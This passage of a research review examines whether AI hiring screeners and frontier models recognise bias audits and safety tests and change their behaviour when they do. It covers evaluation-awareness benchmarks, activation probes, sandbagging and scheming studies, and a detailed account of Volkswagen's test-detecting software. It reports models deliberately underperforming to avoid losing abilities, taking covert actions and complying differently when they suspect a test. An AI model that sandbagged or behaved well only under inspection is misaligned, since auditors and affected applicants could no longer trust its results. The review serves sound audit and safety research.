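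The groups of four came in four types. One type repeated the same profile under names associated with different races. Another repeated a single profile under names associated with one race and gender, and varied only a hobby or a neighbourhood. In the disguised groups, the profiles varied in quality and the researchers rotated the names as in Lukk's design. The placebo groups also had varied profiles, but all the names were associated with one race and gender, so there was no racial difference for a model to respond to.

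In a separate session, the researchers showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. In one version, the model chose from five answers, including a test of fairness or demographic bias. In the other, the model answered in its own words, and the researchers searched the answers for keywords.

| Applications in the group | Groups tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
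|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same profile, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Varied profiles, different races (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Varied profiles, one race and gender (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

In the transparent test, the models tied applicants who differed only in a hobby as consistently as they tied applicants of different races, although the hobby groups involved no racial bias to conceal. This undermines the inference that equal treatment in such a test is a special response to race. The instructions allowed ties and the applicants had identical qualifications, so a tie was the sensible answer.

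This doesn't rule out recognition as a cause. The models also called the hobby groups fairness tests 89% of the time, so apparent recognition may have led them to tie those applicants too. In this experiment, identical content and apparent recognition always occurred together, so no analysis of the results can separate their effects. The transparent groups therefore don't show which applicants the models would have preferred if they couldn't declare a tie.

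The models classified 70% of the disguised groups as fairness tests when they chose from a list of answers, but only 2% when they answered in their own words. The list seems to have prompted the answer, because the models also chose it for 74% of the placebo groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro even chose it for 96% of single applications, which contained no comparison.

Vohra and Ravikiran treat the two figures as lower and upper bounds. The lower bound is probably more informative, because the answers from the list barely distinguish a test of racial bias from a placebo. A model could still recognise a test without mentioning it. Both questions also came after the decision, so even the 89% figure shows only that the models could classify the request when asked, not that they had done so while ranking the applicants.

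### How large a gap the experiment could have missed

The main analysis included 36 planned comparisons across four groups, three fields and three forms of decision. At the usual 5% threshold, that many comparisons would produce about two false positives on average even if the models treated everyone alike. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* therefore applied a stricter standard that accounts for the number of comparisons, and none of the 36 met it. In hiring, shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points on a base of 56%, an impact ratio of about 0.996.

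A null result means little unless the experiment could have found a gap of the size in question. A common convention is that an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error. For the gap between Black and White applicants in the disguised hiring rankings, the standard error was 0.090 places:

2.8 × 0.090 = 0.25 places

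But the largest ranking gap in Lukk's study was only 0.067 places. The planned experiment could easily have missed a gap of that size, so the researchers added 600 groups of applicants to the original 150. This cut the standard error to 0.027. The combined estimate was 0.008 places, and the upper end of its 90% confidence interval was

0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 places

The result makes a penalty of 0.067 places unlikely in hiring. The evidence is weaker because the researchers decided to collect more data after seeing the first estimate. The smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage, so they could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's in either.

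They also checked their method by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. When they reran Lukk's aid prompts on their five models, the gaps were in the same directions as before but were also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

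One of the researchers' own mistakes illustrates a risk of disguised tests. After they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. The schedule had assigned weaker applications to those names, with average scores of 2.96 compared with 3.39 for White names even under the original wording. When the researchers redistributed the applications fairly, the gap disappeared. A transparent test avoids this problem because all the applicants have the same qualifications. An auditor who disguises a test has to check that the groups' qualifications still match overall.

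### Agreement and conflict among other 2026 audits

Newer hiring audits differ on whether current models favour any group. In Gao and colleagues' study, none of the 13 models released since 2024 favoured White applicants. Seven favoured Black applicants by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points, two showed smaller gaps that would not be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. These gaps are in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found, although the race gaps are smaller.

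These results are harder to reconcile with those of Vohra and Ravikiran. Their interval for the shortlisting gap, −0.5 to 0.2 points, makes an average preference of one point in either direction unlikely. The two studies share only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black applicants by 1.0 point in Gao and colleagues' audit but showed no clear gap in Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings or rankings. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues named a real company, job title and location in each prompt, while Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts said only that an application was under review. The studies also differ in résumés, names and sample sizes, so this explanation is a guess.

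The form of the question can matter even when the profiles come from the same source. Morla and colleagues, who wrote the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used, asked four models for a decision and a score, which in hiring ran from 0 to 100. They also varied how much deliberation the prompt requested. Four of their 34 combinations of model, field and prompt showed a consistent difference between groups, all of them in hiring. In each of the four, applicants with White male names had the lowest average score, by 1.4 to 2.7 points. In one combination, Claude Sonnet selected 50.0% of them and 64.6% of applicants with Black female names, an impact ratio of 0.77, though this comes from only 24 profiles. Each application went to the model in a separate request, so the models could not have detected that the applications were matched.

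Forcing a model to choose can also make it look biased. *Beyond the Name* (2026) covers 41,717 paired comparisons by nine open-weight models. Its forced-choice format produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination in a bias audit. The study attributes the figure to the format and the order of the applicants. Order also mattered in two other audits, but in different ways. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested slightly favoured whoever came first, while the four models Roy and colleagues tested were more likely to pick the stronger of two résumés when it came second. Auditors have to rotate the order because the direction of its effect is hard to predict.

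Roy and colleagues found that surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes had no overall effect on scores. Some applicants with the same résumé received very different scores, such as 55 and 78. But the researchers picked out these examples after seeing the results, and the differences went in both directions, so these examples don't establish a consistent bias.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job postings across six open-weight models and found bias in the more familiar direction. Assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that subtly signalled exclusion lowered those of non-White candidates. The effects came mainly from explicit labels stating each candidate's demographic group. Such labels make the purpose of a test easier to guess than names do, so one would expect little bias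 here if recognizing a test reliably led models to treat people more fairly.

### Separating context from recognition

A realistic prompt can change a hiring decision for reasons unrelated to testing. It may set a higher bar, describe a different job or give the model more material for rationalising a preference. It may also remove signs of a test. Karvonen and Marks changed all of these together, so their results can't show which one mattered. The results do establish that an audit with a bare prompt can miss gaps that appear with an employer's full prompt, which is reason enough to audit the full prompt.

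Evidence that models conceal bias when they recognise a test is much weaker. Lukk's aid experiment is the most suggestive, but it didn't measure recognition and its figures mix bias with noise. Vohra and Ravikiran did measure recognition. Their five models could identify a transparent fairness test, but in hiring they treated racial groups nearly alike even when the test was disguised. This is good evidence against a large hidden bias in those models with those prompts. It doesn't rule out such a bias in other models, or in the same models when the prompt includes an employer's name, culture and cut-off.

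A researcher could separate the two causes by starting with a realistic prompt that produces a gap and changing only the signs of a test. Suppose a screener favours one group by 8 points when it reads applications in the employer's usual format. The researcher then resubmits them with a line saying they are part of a fairness audit. If the gap stays at 8 points, recognition isn't reducing it. If the gap falls to 1 point, recognition might be the cause, but the line also reminds the model to be fair. A third version could give the same reminder while saying that the applicants are real and the decisions will take effect. If the gap is small in the audit version but stays near 8 points in the third, the model is responding to the test rather than the reminder.

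## Experiments on whether frontier models recognise tests and act on it

AI safety researchers have varied the signs that a model is being tested and measured how it responds, mostly using harmful requests rather than job applications. Many language models can tell tests from real use better than chance. Whether this changes their behaviour depends on the model, the task and how the researchers intervened. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Evidence that a model does one of these is often weak evidence that it does the others.

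### Asking models to identify tests

The simplest way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript of a conversation or of an agent's steps and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with nine frontier models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which updates the method Needham and colleagues used, gives the highest scores in their study as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a human score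 of 0.819 from Needham and colleagues' study.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and its score for that transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test. One question asked whether the likely motive was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. Another asked whether the requester seemed to already know what a good response would look like. The AUROC for separating test transcripts from real ones ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model had the highest AUROC.

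These scores depend partly on method. Using the same questions for every model, as Needham and colleagues did, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The source of the real transcripts also mattered, because every model rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model in the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it ought to explain none. So the benchmarks partly measure sensitivity to writing style.

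Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

A high AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that an audit would be badly wrong, because a model can also mistake real work for a test. Suppose a screener selects one group less often than another by *G* percentage points, except when it classifies an application as a test and treats the groups alike. If it recognises a share *r* of test applications and wrongly flags a share *f* of real ones, the auditor measures a gap of (1 − *r*) × *G*, while real applicants face a gap of (1 − *f*) × *G*. The audit therefore understates the gap by

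(*r* − *f*) × *G*

If *G* is 15 points, *r* is 80% and *f* is 20%, the auditor finds a gap of 3 points, while real applicants face a gap of 12 points. If the screener instead flags 90% of tests and 85% of real applications as tests, the audit understates the gap by less than a point. None of these studies measured *f* for a hiring tool.

Nayan and colleagues found evidence that *f* could be high. They tested 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters on the chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' benchmark. Of these, 24 beat chance, and the best scored 0.714. They then used 5,733 prompts that separated format from purpose, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual messages. The highest score fell to 0.622, and one model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Several models had judged by format and labelled almost everything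 that looked like a benchmark question as a test.

### Reading a model's reasoning and activations

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can search those steps for remarks about being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models made such remarks in under 5% of cases in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few. But Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more often than its earlier models.

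The UK AI Security Institute compared remarks with recognition in three Claude models. It tested whether they would sabotage AI safety research in simulated work at an AI company, and Anthropic published the results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned an evaluation unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
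| Recognised a single test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at identifying tests, but someone who read only its reasoning would have concluded that it recognised fewer of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), states that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

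A third method is to look for recognition in a model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied it to six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in their framing. For example, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. As Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender, they found a direction in each layer's activations along which the two sets of prompts differed. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along that direction, with higher scores for activations more like those for real use.

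At the best layer, the scores separated an honesty benchmark from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, although some layers did worse than chance. The benchmark and the conversations also differed in topic and length, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole result because the direction came from matched pairs.

Heidari and colleagues then checked whether the models were more likely to mention a test on prompts with test-like activations. The connection was weak, with rank correlations below 0.19 for every model and layer. This is partly because the models so rarely mentioned tests. If a share *p* of answers contain a mention, the correlation with a continuous score cannot exceed roughly

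√[3 × *p* × (1 − *p*)]

The highest possible correlation is about 0.39 for Qwen3-32B, where mentions appear in 5.3% of answers. It is only about 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where they appear in 0.17%, so a strong correlation was impossible for that model. Qwen3-32B's actual correlation was 0.188, well below its maximum, compared with 0.134 for a random direction.

The direction still seems to have some effect on what models write. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the evaluation side, three of the four models mentioned tests more often. The fourth gave erratic results and sometimes no answer.

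Two of the models, from the Olmo family, have public checkpoints from different stages of training. The distinction between tests and real use was already present after pretraining and became clearer after the developers trained the models on example conversations. This fits Ferrara's suggestion that a model could learn from pretraining text what an evaluation looks like. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the internal signal increases with size across 15 models. When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly, size mattered less. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07 to the AUROC, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17.

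### Unspoken awareness

If a model stops mentioning tests, it may have stopped recognising them or just stopped writing about them. Researchers could in principle use the model's activations to tell which, but they need known cases of silent recognition to check their methods. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create such cases in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, without discussing tests in its reasoning.

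The researchers then tried to use the model's activations to predict the sign before it appeared. They used ten probes like those of Heidari and colleagues, 22 measures based on words that the activations favoured, and a second model trained to answer questions about activations. None predicted it reliably.

Probes have succeeded elsewhere, but on different tasks. A probe can separate maths problems from chats without revealing whether the model treated a particular maths problem as a test. The sign is also an imperfect label. It appeared on nearly all questions from a general knowledge benchmark but on only 5% of requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, although the original model had remarked on being evaluated in 14% of its responses to the same set. In one set of agent scenarios the sign almost never appeared, even when the model was told in the prompt that the interaction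 was an evaluation. Some of the failed predictions may therefore come from errors in the label rather than in the detector.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time, and gave no formal assessment. In a statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

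Apollo reported high levels of these remarks in a model that made them in only 2.3% of the UK institute's tests. The two evaluators used different scenarios, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model. An employment auditor therefore couldn't assume that a rate from a developer's system card applied to a set of résumés.

Anthropic similarly declined to publish full results from its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests. Because the suite consisted of variations on three stories, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised many of them without saying so. Neither New York's rule nor the AI Act requires an assessor to consider whether a hiring tool's good results came from recognising the test.

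### Changing awareness and measuring behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that recognition while keeping the task the same. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, did this with three open-weight reasoning models. They collected passages in which the models speculated that they were being tested and passages in which the models only worked on the task. They used the difference in activations between the two sets to find a direction for test awareness, then edited the models' parameters to strengthen or weaken that awareness. In QwQ-32B, strengthening it raised the share of responses showing awareness from 17.7% to 57.9%, and weakening it lowered the share to 0.8%.

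The main test of behaviour consisted of 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript. One version of each task named a real university and the other an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the task:

| Model | University | Awareness weakened | Unedited | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
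| QwQ-32B | Invented | 53.0% | 69.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 68.0% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 15.4% | 20.8% | 40.2% |

Two of the models carried out more harmful tasks when the researchers strengthened the models' awareness of being tested, perhaps because forging a transcript in a test harms nobody. If such a model recognised a safety test, the results would exaggerate the danger. Qwen3-32B carried out about twice as many harmful tasks when the researchers weakened this awareness, so it would look safer than it is in a test it recognised.

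Qwen3-32B also became slightly more compliant when awareness was stronger. Both edits might have damaged its tendency to refuse, whatever their effect on awareness. Nayan and colleagues checked for this problem in their steering experiments and found that random directions didn't reproduce the effect, but they used other models. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in behaviour on HarmBench or on their own earlier set of harmful prompts. They suspect that the model they used to judge those longer answers missed partial compliance.

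Other researchers changed the prompt instead of the model. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models HarmBench requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real.

Calling the situation real had at least as large an effect as calling it a test, so both statements may simply make the models more careful. A study with only the first two conditions would have seemed to show that models behave better when they know about a test.

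*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to a fairness audit, since it measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. When the researchers added a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, the bias fell greatly in almost all of the models they tried. They argue that the original bias was unlikely to result from hidden awareness of the test, because the announcement would have changed little if the models had already recognised it. That seems too strong, as an explicit statement could turn a vague suspicion into near certainty. The sentence might also have worked as a general warning to be careful. Either way, an auditor who told these models they were being tested would have underestimated their bias.

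Developers have run comparable experiments on their own models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested sometimes made it more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. Anthropic also suppressed internal signs of this awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, the model then cooperated more with misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

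### Why the studies disagree

Studies that find an effect and studies that find little often intervened at different points. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write type hints, a kind of Python annotation, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adjusting the model's activations made it behave in a test as it did with real users. Because Hua and colleagues had trained the link between recognition and behaviour into the model, their experiment shows that an auditor with access to a model's activations might be able to undo such a link, but not that other models have one.

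Two other studies edited models' written reasoning. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed remarks about evaluation and found that this changed how often models took covert actions (ones they hid from the people they worked for). Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models and found small effects at most.

A model may still recognise a test after its remark about the test is deleted, which could explain Knecht and colleagues' result. Heidari and colleagues' weak correlations are consistent with this. Jonnalagadda (2026) makes a related distinction in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, a draft report that changes the prompt instead of the reasoning. A cue in the prompt can affect everything the model writes, whereas a sentence inserted into the reasoning comes after the model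 has processed the request.

But this can't explain why Knecht and colleagues disagree with Schoen and colleagues, who also edited the reasoning. Differences in the models and tasks are more likely causes. Schoen and colleagues studied models that had been specially trained against scheming, in situations where a model might hide what it did. Being evaluated is relevant to whether a model hides something, but less relevant to many ordinary benchmark questions, so a remark about evaluation may give a model no reason to answer those questions differently.

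Models can differ even within one task, as Abdelnabi and Salem's table shows. Nayan and colleagues found that different measures of awareness were mostly unrelated across models, with only one of 15 correlations statistically significant. That correlation showed that models that were better at identifying tests were also more sensitive to changes in framing. An auditor who knows that a model can identify tests therefore has some reason to check its sensitivity to framing, but little basis for predicting how its behaviour would change.

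A small effect could still change the result of a bias audit. If one group's selection rate is 40% and recognition of the test raises the other group's rate from 31% to 33%, the impact ratio rises from 0.775 to 0.825, crossing the four-fifths threshold.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging makes a model look less able than it is, not fairer, so an auditor has to expose it by getting the model to show an ability that it didn't show before. For a biased screener that recognises an audit, the auditor instead has to find out how it treats people outside the test.

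Some demonstrations rely on direct instructions. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while keeping up their performance on general questions. This showed that the models could underperform selectively, but not that they would do so without being told to.

In *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would underperform without being asked to. They gave models a goal and let them read a document saying that high arithmetic scores would lead the developer to remove some of the models' abilities. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then gave more wrong answers. The document gave them an unusually clear reason to do badly, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without one.

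Methods for detecting sandbagging remain unreliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify the underperforming models. Examining the models' activations was more promising than judging from their answers alone. A little extra training on correct answers restored the underperforming models' abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

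Sandbagging could also distort measurements of evaluation awareness. A model that deliberately gave wrong answers to *EvalDetectBench*'s questions would seem less able to identify tests than it is, and Li and colleagues name this as an open problem.

At work, underperformance would matter most on tests for abilities that an employer or regulator would prefer a tool not to have. Suppose a company wants software to summarise staff messages, and its workers' representatives ask whether the software can infer who belongs to a union. In a test with messages from 200 employees, half of them union members, it classifies 104 people (52%) correctly, which is no better than guessing. The company approves the software as harmless. If its real accuracy is 85%, managers could use it to identify members, or the software could take membership into account when it recommends people for promotion. A scheduling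 tool that underperformed on a test of whether it can infer illness from absences would pose a similar risk.

None of the experiments described here shows a workplace tool recognising a test and acting on it. A poor score might have a more ordinary explanation, such as a badly worded test prompt or a model that has learned to avoid guessing about sensitive traits. In the second case, the employer's own prompt could later lead the model to guess the same trait under another name, such as "risk of collective action".

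The workers' representatives could avoid the problem by training a simple classifier on the same messages. If it correctly classified 80% of a separate group of employees, the messages would clearly contain the information, whatever the vendor's software had scored. They could also check whether the software's recommendations differed between members and comparable non-members. Neither check depends on the software performing at its full ability in a test.

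### What carries over to employment systems

An audit with invented applicants would contain many of the cues used in these experiments. Abdelnabi and Salem used placeholder names such as "Test University" and web addresses containing words like "mock" to suggest that a task wasn't real, and a careless auditor could put similar details into a résumé. Instructions that mention fairness and requests whose sender seems to know the right answer already would also be cues. Models can recognise matched applications as a fairness test when they see them together.

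Ordinary hiring work can look like a test too. A screener receives the same instructions thousands of times, with no greeting or follow-up question, and often returns only a number. Li and colleagues dropped one of Needham and colleagues' questions because it assumed that real requests always come from people, and so misclassified automated traffic such as an email-sorting system. Résumé screening is automated in the same way. Most of the real transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* were chats and coding sessions, which are probably easier to distinguish from tests than a screener's daily work. If so, *f* in the earlier formula would be higher for screening, and the audit's error would be smaller. Models have also mistaken real systems for tests outside benchmarks.

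An agent that manages staff would have more evidence about whether it was being tested. For instance, it could check whether an applicant's former employer exists. In Needham and colleagues' study, models scored highest at recognising tests when they were shown agents' transcripts, although those transcripts didn't come from management work.

The evidence that models act on recognising a test is harder to apply to hiring audits. Most of it concerns harmful requests, which a model can refuse once it recognises a test. A screener that recognises a single résumé as part of a bias test has no equally obvious response, because it can't see the matching application. It could compensate for the applicant's apparent race, but it might overcorrect, or it might not represent its bias in a form it could correct. *Value Leakage* suggests that announcing an evaluation can reduce at least some kinds of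 bias. None of these studies suppressed a model's awareness of testing and then measured its hiring decisions, which would be the most direct evidence.

A tool can also do better in an audit than in use without recognising that it is being tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model became more self-interested. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training material was harmful. Its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew when reasoning was switched off. The change was at least as large on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, so recognition probably wasn't the cause.

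A hiring audit could miss a race gap if the model reasons during the test but not in use. Karvonen and Marks found that asking commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning removed the race gap in one of their realistic scenarios. A vendor might test its screener with reasoning switched on, and an employer with 50,000 applications might switch it off to save money. An auditor should therefore use the employer's reasoning setting and repeat the test if the employer changes it.

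## Recorded cases of conduct that changed under inspection

Conduct clearly changed under inspection in four cases outside the laboratory, which involved diesel cars, a ride-hailing app, an advertising database and an AI leaderboard. People arranged the change in all four, so the cases are better evidence of what companies will do than of what models learn. They also show how outsiders can discover such a change, whatever its cause.

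### Volkswagen's diesel software

Before a manufacturer can sell a car, regulators require a laboratory emissions test. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds. The main American pattern, called FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Because the pattern is public, anyone can repeat the test and check the result, but manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like.

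In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars sold in the United States, including Audis and Porsches, had such software. In normal driving, the 2-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, and the 3-litre cars up to nine times. *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (Muncrief, German and Schultz, 2016) reports that Volkswagen acknowledged that some 11 million cars worldwide had similar software.

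Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed the detection method from the engine computer's code and technical documents. It worked roughly as follows:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all were within set ranges, the car began in test mode.
2. The software then tracked the distance driven, *d*, against the time elapsed, *t*. It compared them with stored bands, each of which followed one or more official tests. A drive still matched a band as long as lower(*t*) ≤ *d* ≤ upper(*t*).
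3. Once the car left a band, the software ruled out that band for the rest of the drive. When it had ruled out every band, it switched to road mode.

If a band allows a distance of 5 to 7 kilometres after ten minutes, a motorway driver who has covered 15 by then is clearly not following that test. The software could also leave test mode based on other measurements, such as the number of engine revolutions since the start.

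The temperature ranges were so wide that almost any start qualified. The pressure had to be at least 795 hectopascals, which is typical of an altitude of about 2,000 metres, so a car that started much higher would normally not enter test mode. Early versions had no distance bands, later ones had seven, and from 2009 some had ten. Three of the ten also included a steering check. Because a driver on rollers has no reason to steer, the check ruled out a test once the driver had turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second.

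The software treated a drive as a test until something ruled that out. This made sense for the manufacturer because the regulator could catch the company if the software mistook a test for a commute, whereas the opposite mistake only made the car run cleanly for a while and lose some performance. A vendor that built a similar switch into a hiring tool would have the same reason to treat doubtful applications as tests, and some real applicants would then be treated more fairly.

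Reducing the emissions controls on the road also made the filter that traps soot in Volkswagen's cars last longer. According to a legal complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would otherwise have lasted only 50,000 miles, far short of the 120,000 the company had to meet.

Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, wrote the detection code and that Volkswagen enabled it. They found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the computer's code, although carmakers chose its settings. A hiring vendor and an employer could divide responsibility in a similar way, with the vendor supplying a feature and the employer choosing how to use it.

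Other carmakers have used simpler cues. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors made some Cadillacs burn a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This solved a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so they didn't detect the excess. The company paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars. Contag and colleagues also found a timer-based device in the Fiat 500X. Volkswagen's 3-litre cars used a timer too, and it changed the engine's settings after roughly the length of the official test.

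### The on-road study that exposed the gap

The discovery began with an independent study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, not with an official inspection. In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five Californian routes covering motorways, cities and hills.

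Two cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory test at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-quality regulator, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The first car emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre in the laboratory, about half the limit of 0.0435. On the road it emitted at least 15 times the limit, or 0.65 grams per kilometre, which is about 30 times the laboratory figure.

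Several details made an innocent explanation less likely. The researchers had checked the cars and found no faults. The laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally increases emissions, while the road tests began with warm engines, so on that count the road results should have been lower. The third car met the limit on four of the five routes, so real driving alone did not push a diesel far above it. But in the hills this car emitted about ten times the limit, which shows why the researchers needed more than one route.

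A road test would also have missed the problem if it had consisted only of flat stretches driven with cruise control on, where the second car stayed below the emissions limit. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the same car averaged six times the limit.

Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or conclude that anyone had cheated, and they warned against generalising from three cars. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015), published by the researchers' own West Virginia University, later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The Thompson study appeared in May 2014, and EPA accused Volkswagen 16 months later. By then the software had been in American cars since the 2009 models. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty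 of $2.8 billion.

Comparing road and laboratory results revealed the gap but not what caused it. Contag and colleagues later searched 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. They relied on technical documents that car enthusiasts had circulated online and could not fully confirm that these were authentic, though the key parts matched the code. This kind of search can find switches that someone wrote, but not ones that a model learned. The same limit applies to inspecting the source code that EU authorities can demand from hiring vendors.

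### Tests that manufacturers cannot predict

A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA wrote to all manufacturers, telling them to expect tests beyond the standard ones, in any conditions that drivers could reasonably encounter (EPA, 2015). It did not describe the extra tests. California's regulator, CARB, announced enhanced testing on the same principle. Manufacturers can program a car to recognise a published pattern of speeds more easily than one they have never seen.

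The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2011) already allowed EPA to test cars under other driving conditions when looking for a defeat device. For years the agency had the power to run the kind of test that might have caught Volkswagen. This suggests that giving an employment regulator similar powers would achieve little unless it also had a reason and a budget to use them.

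The European Union changed its rules more extensively. It introduced an on-road test in 2017, which forced manufacturers to adopt more robust emissions controls, according to DieselNet's *EU*. The European Court of Auditors reports that member states must now also test cars already on the road, and that the European Commission can test vehicles itself and impose penalties. Manufacturers must therefore consider how a car performs after approval as well as during the approval test.

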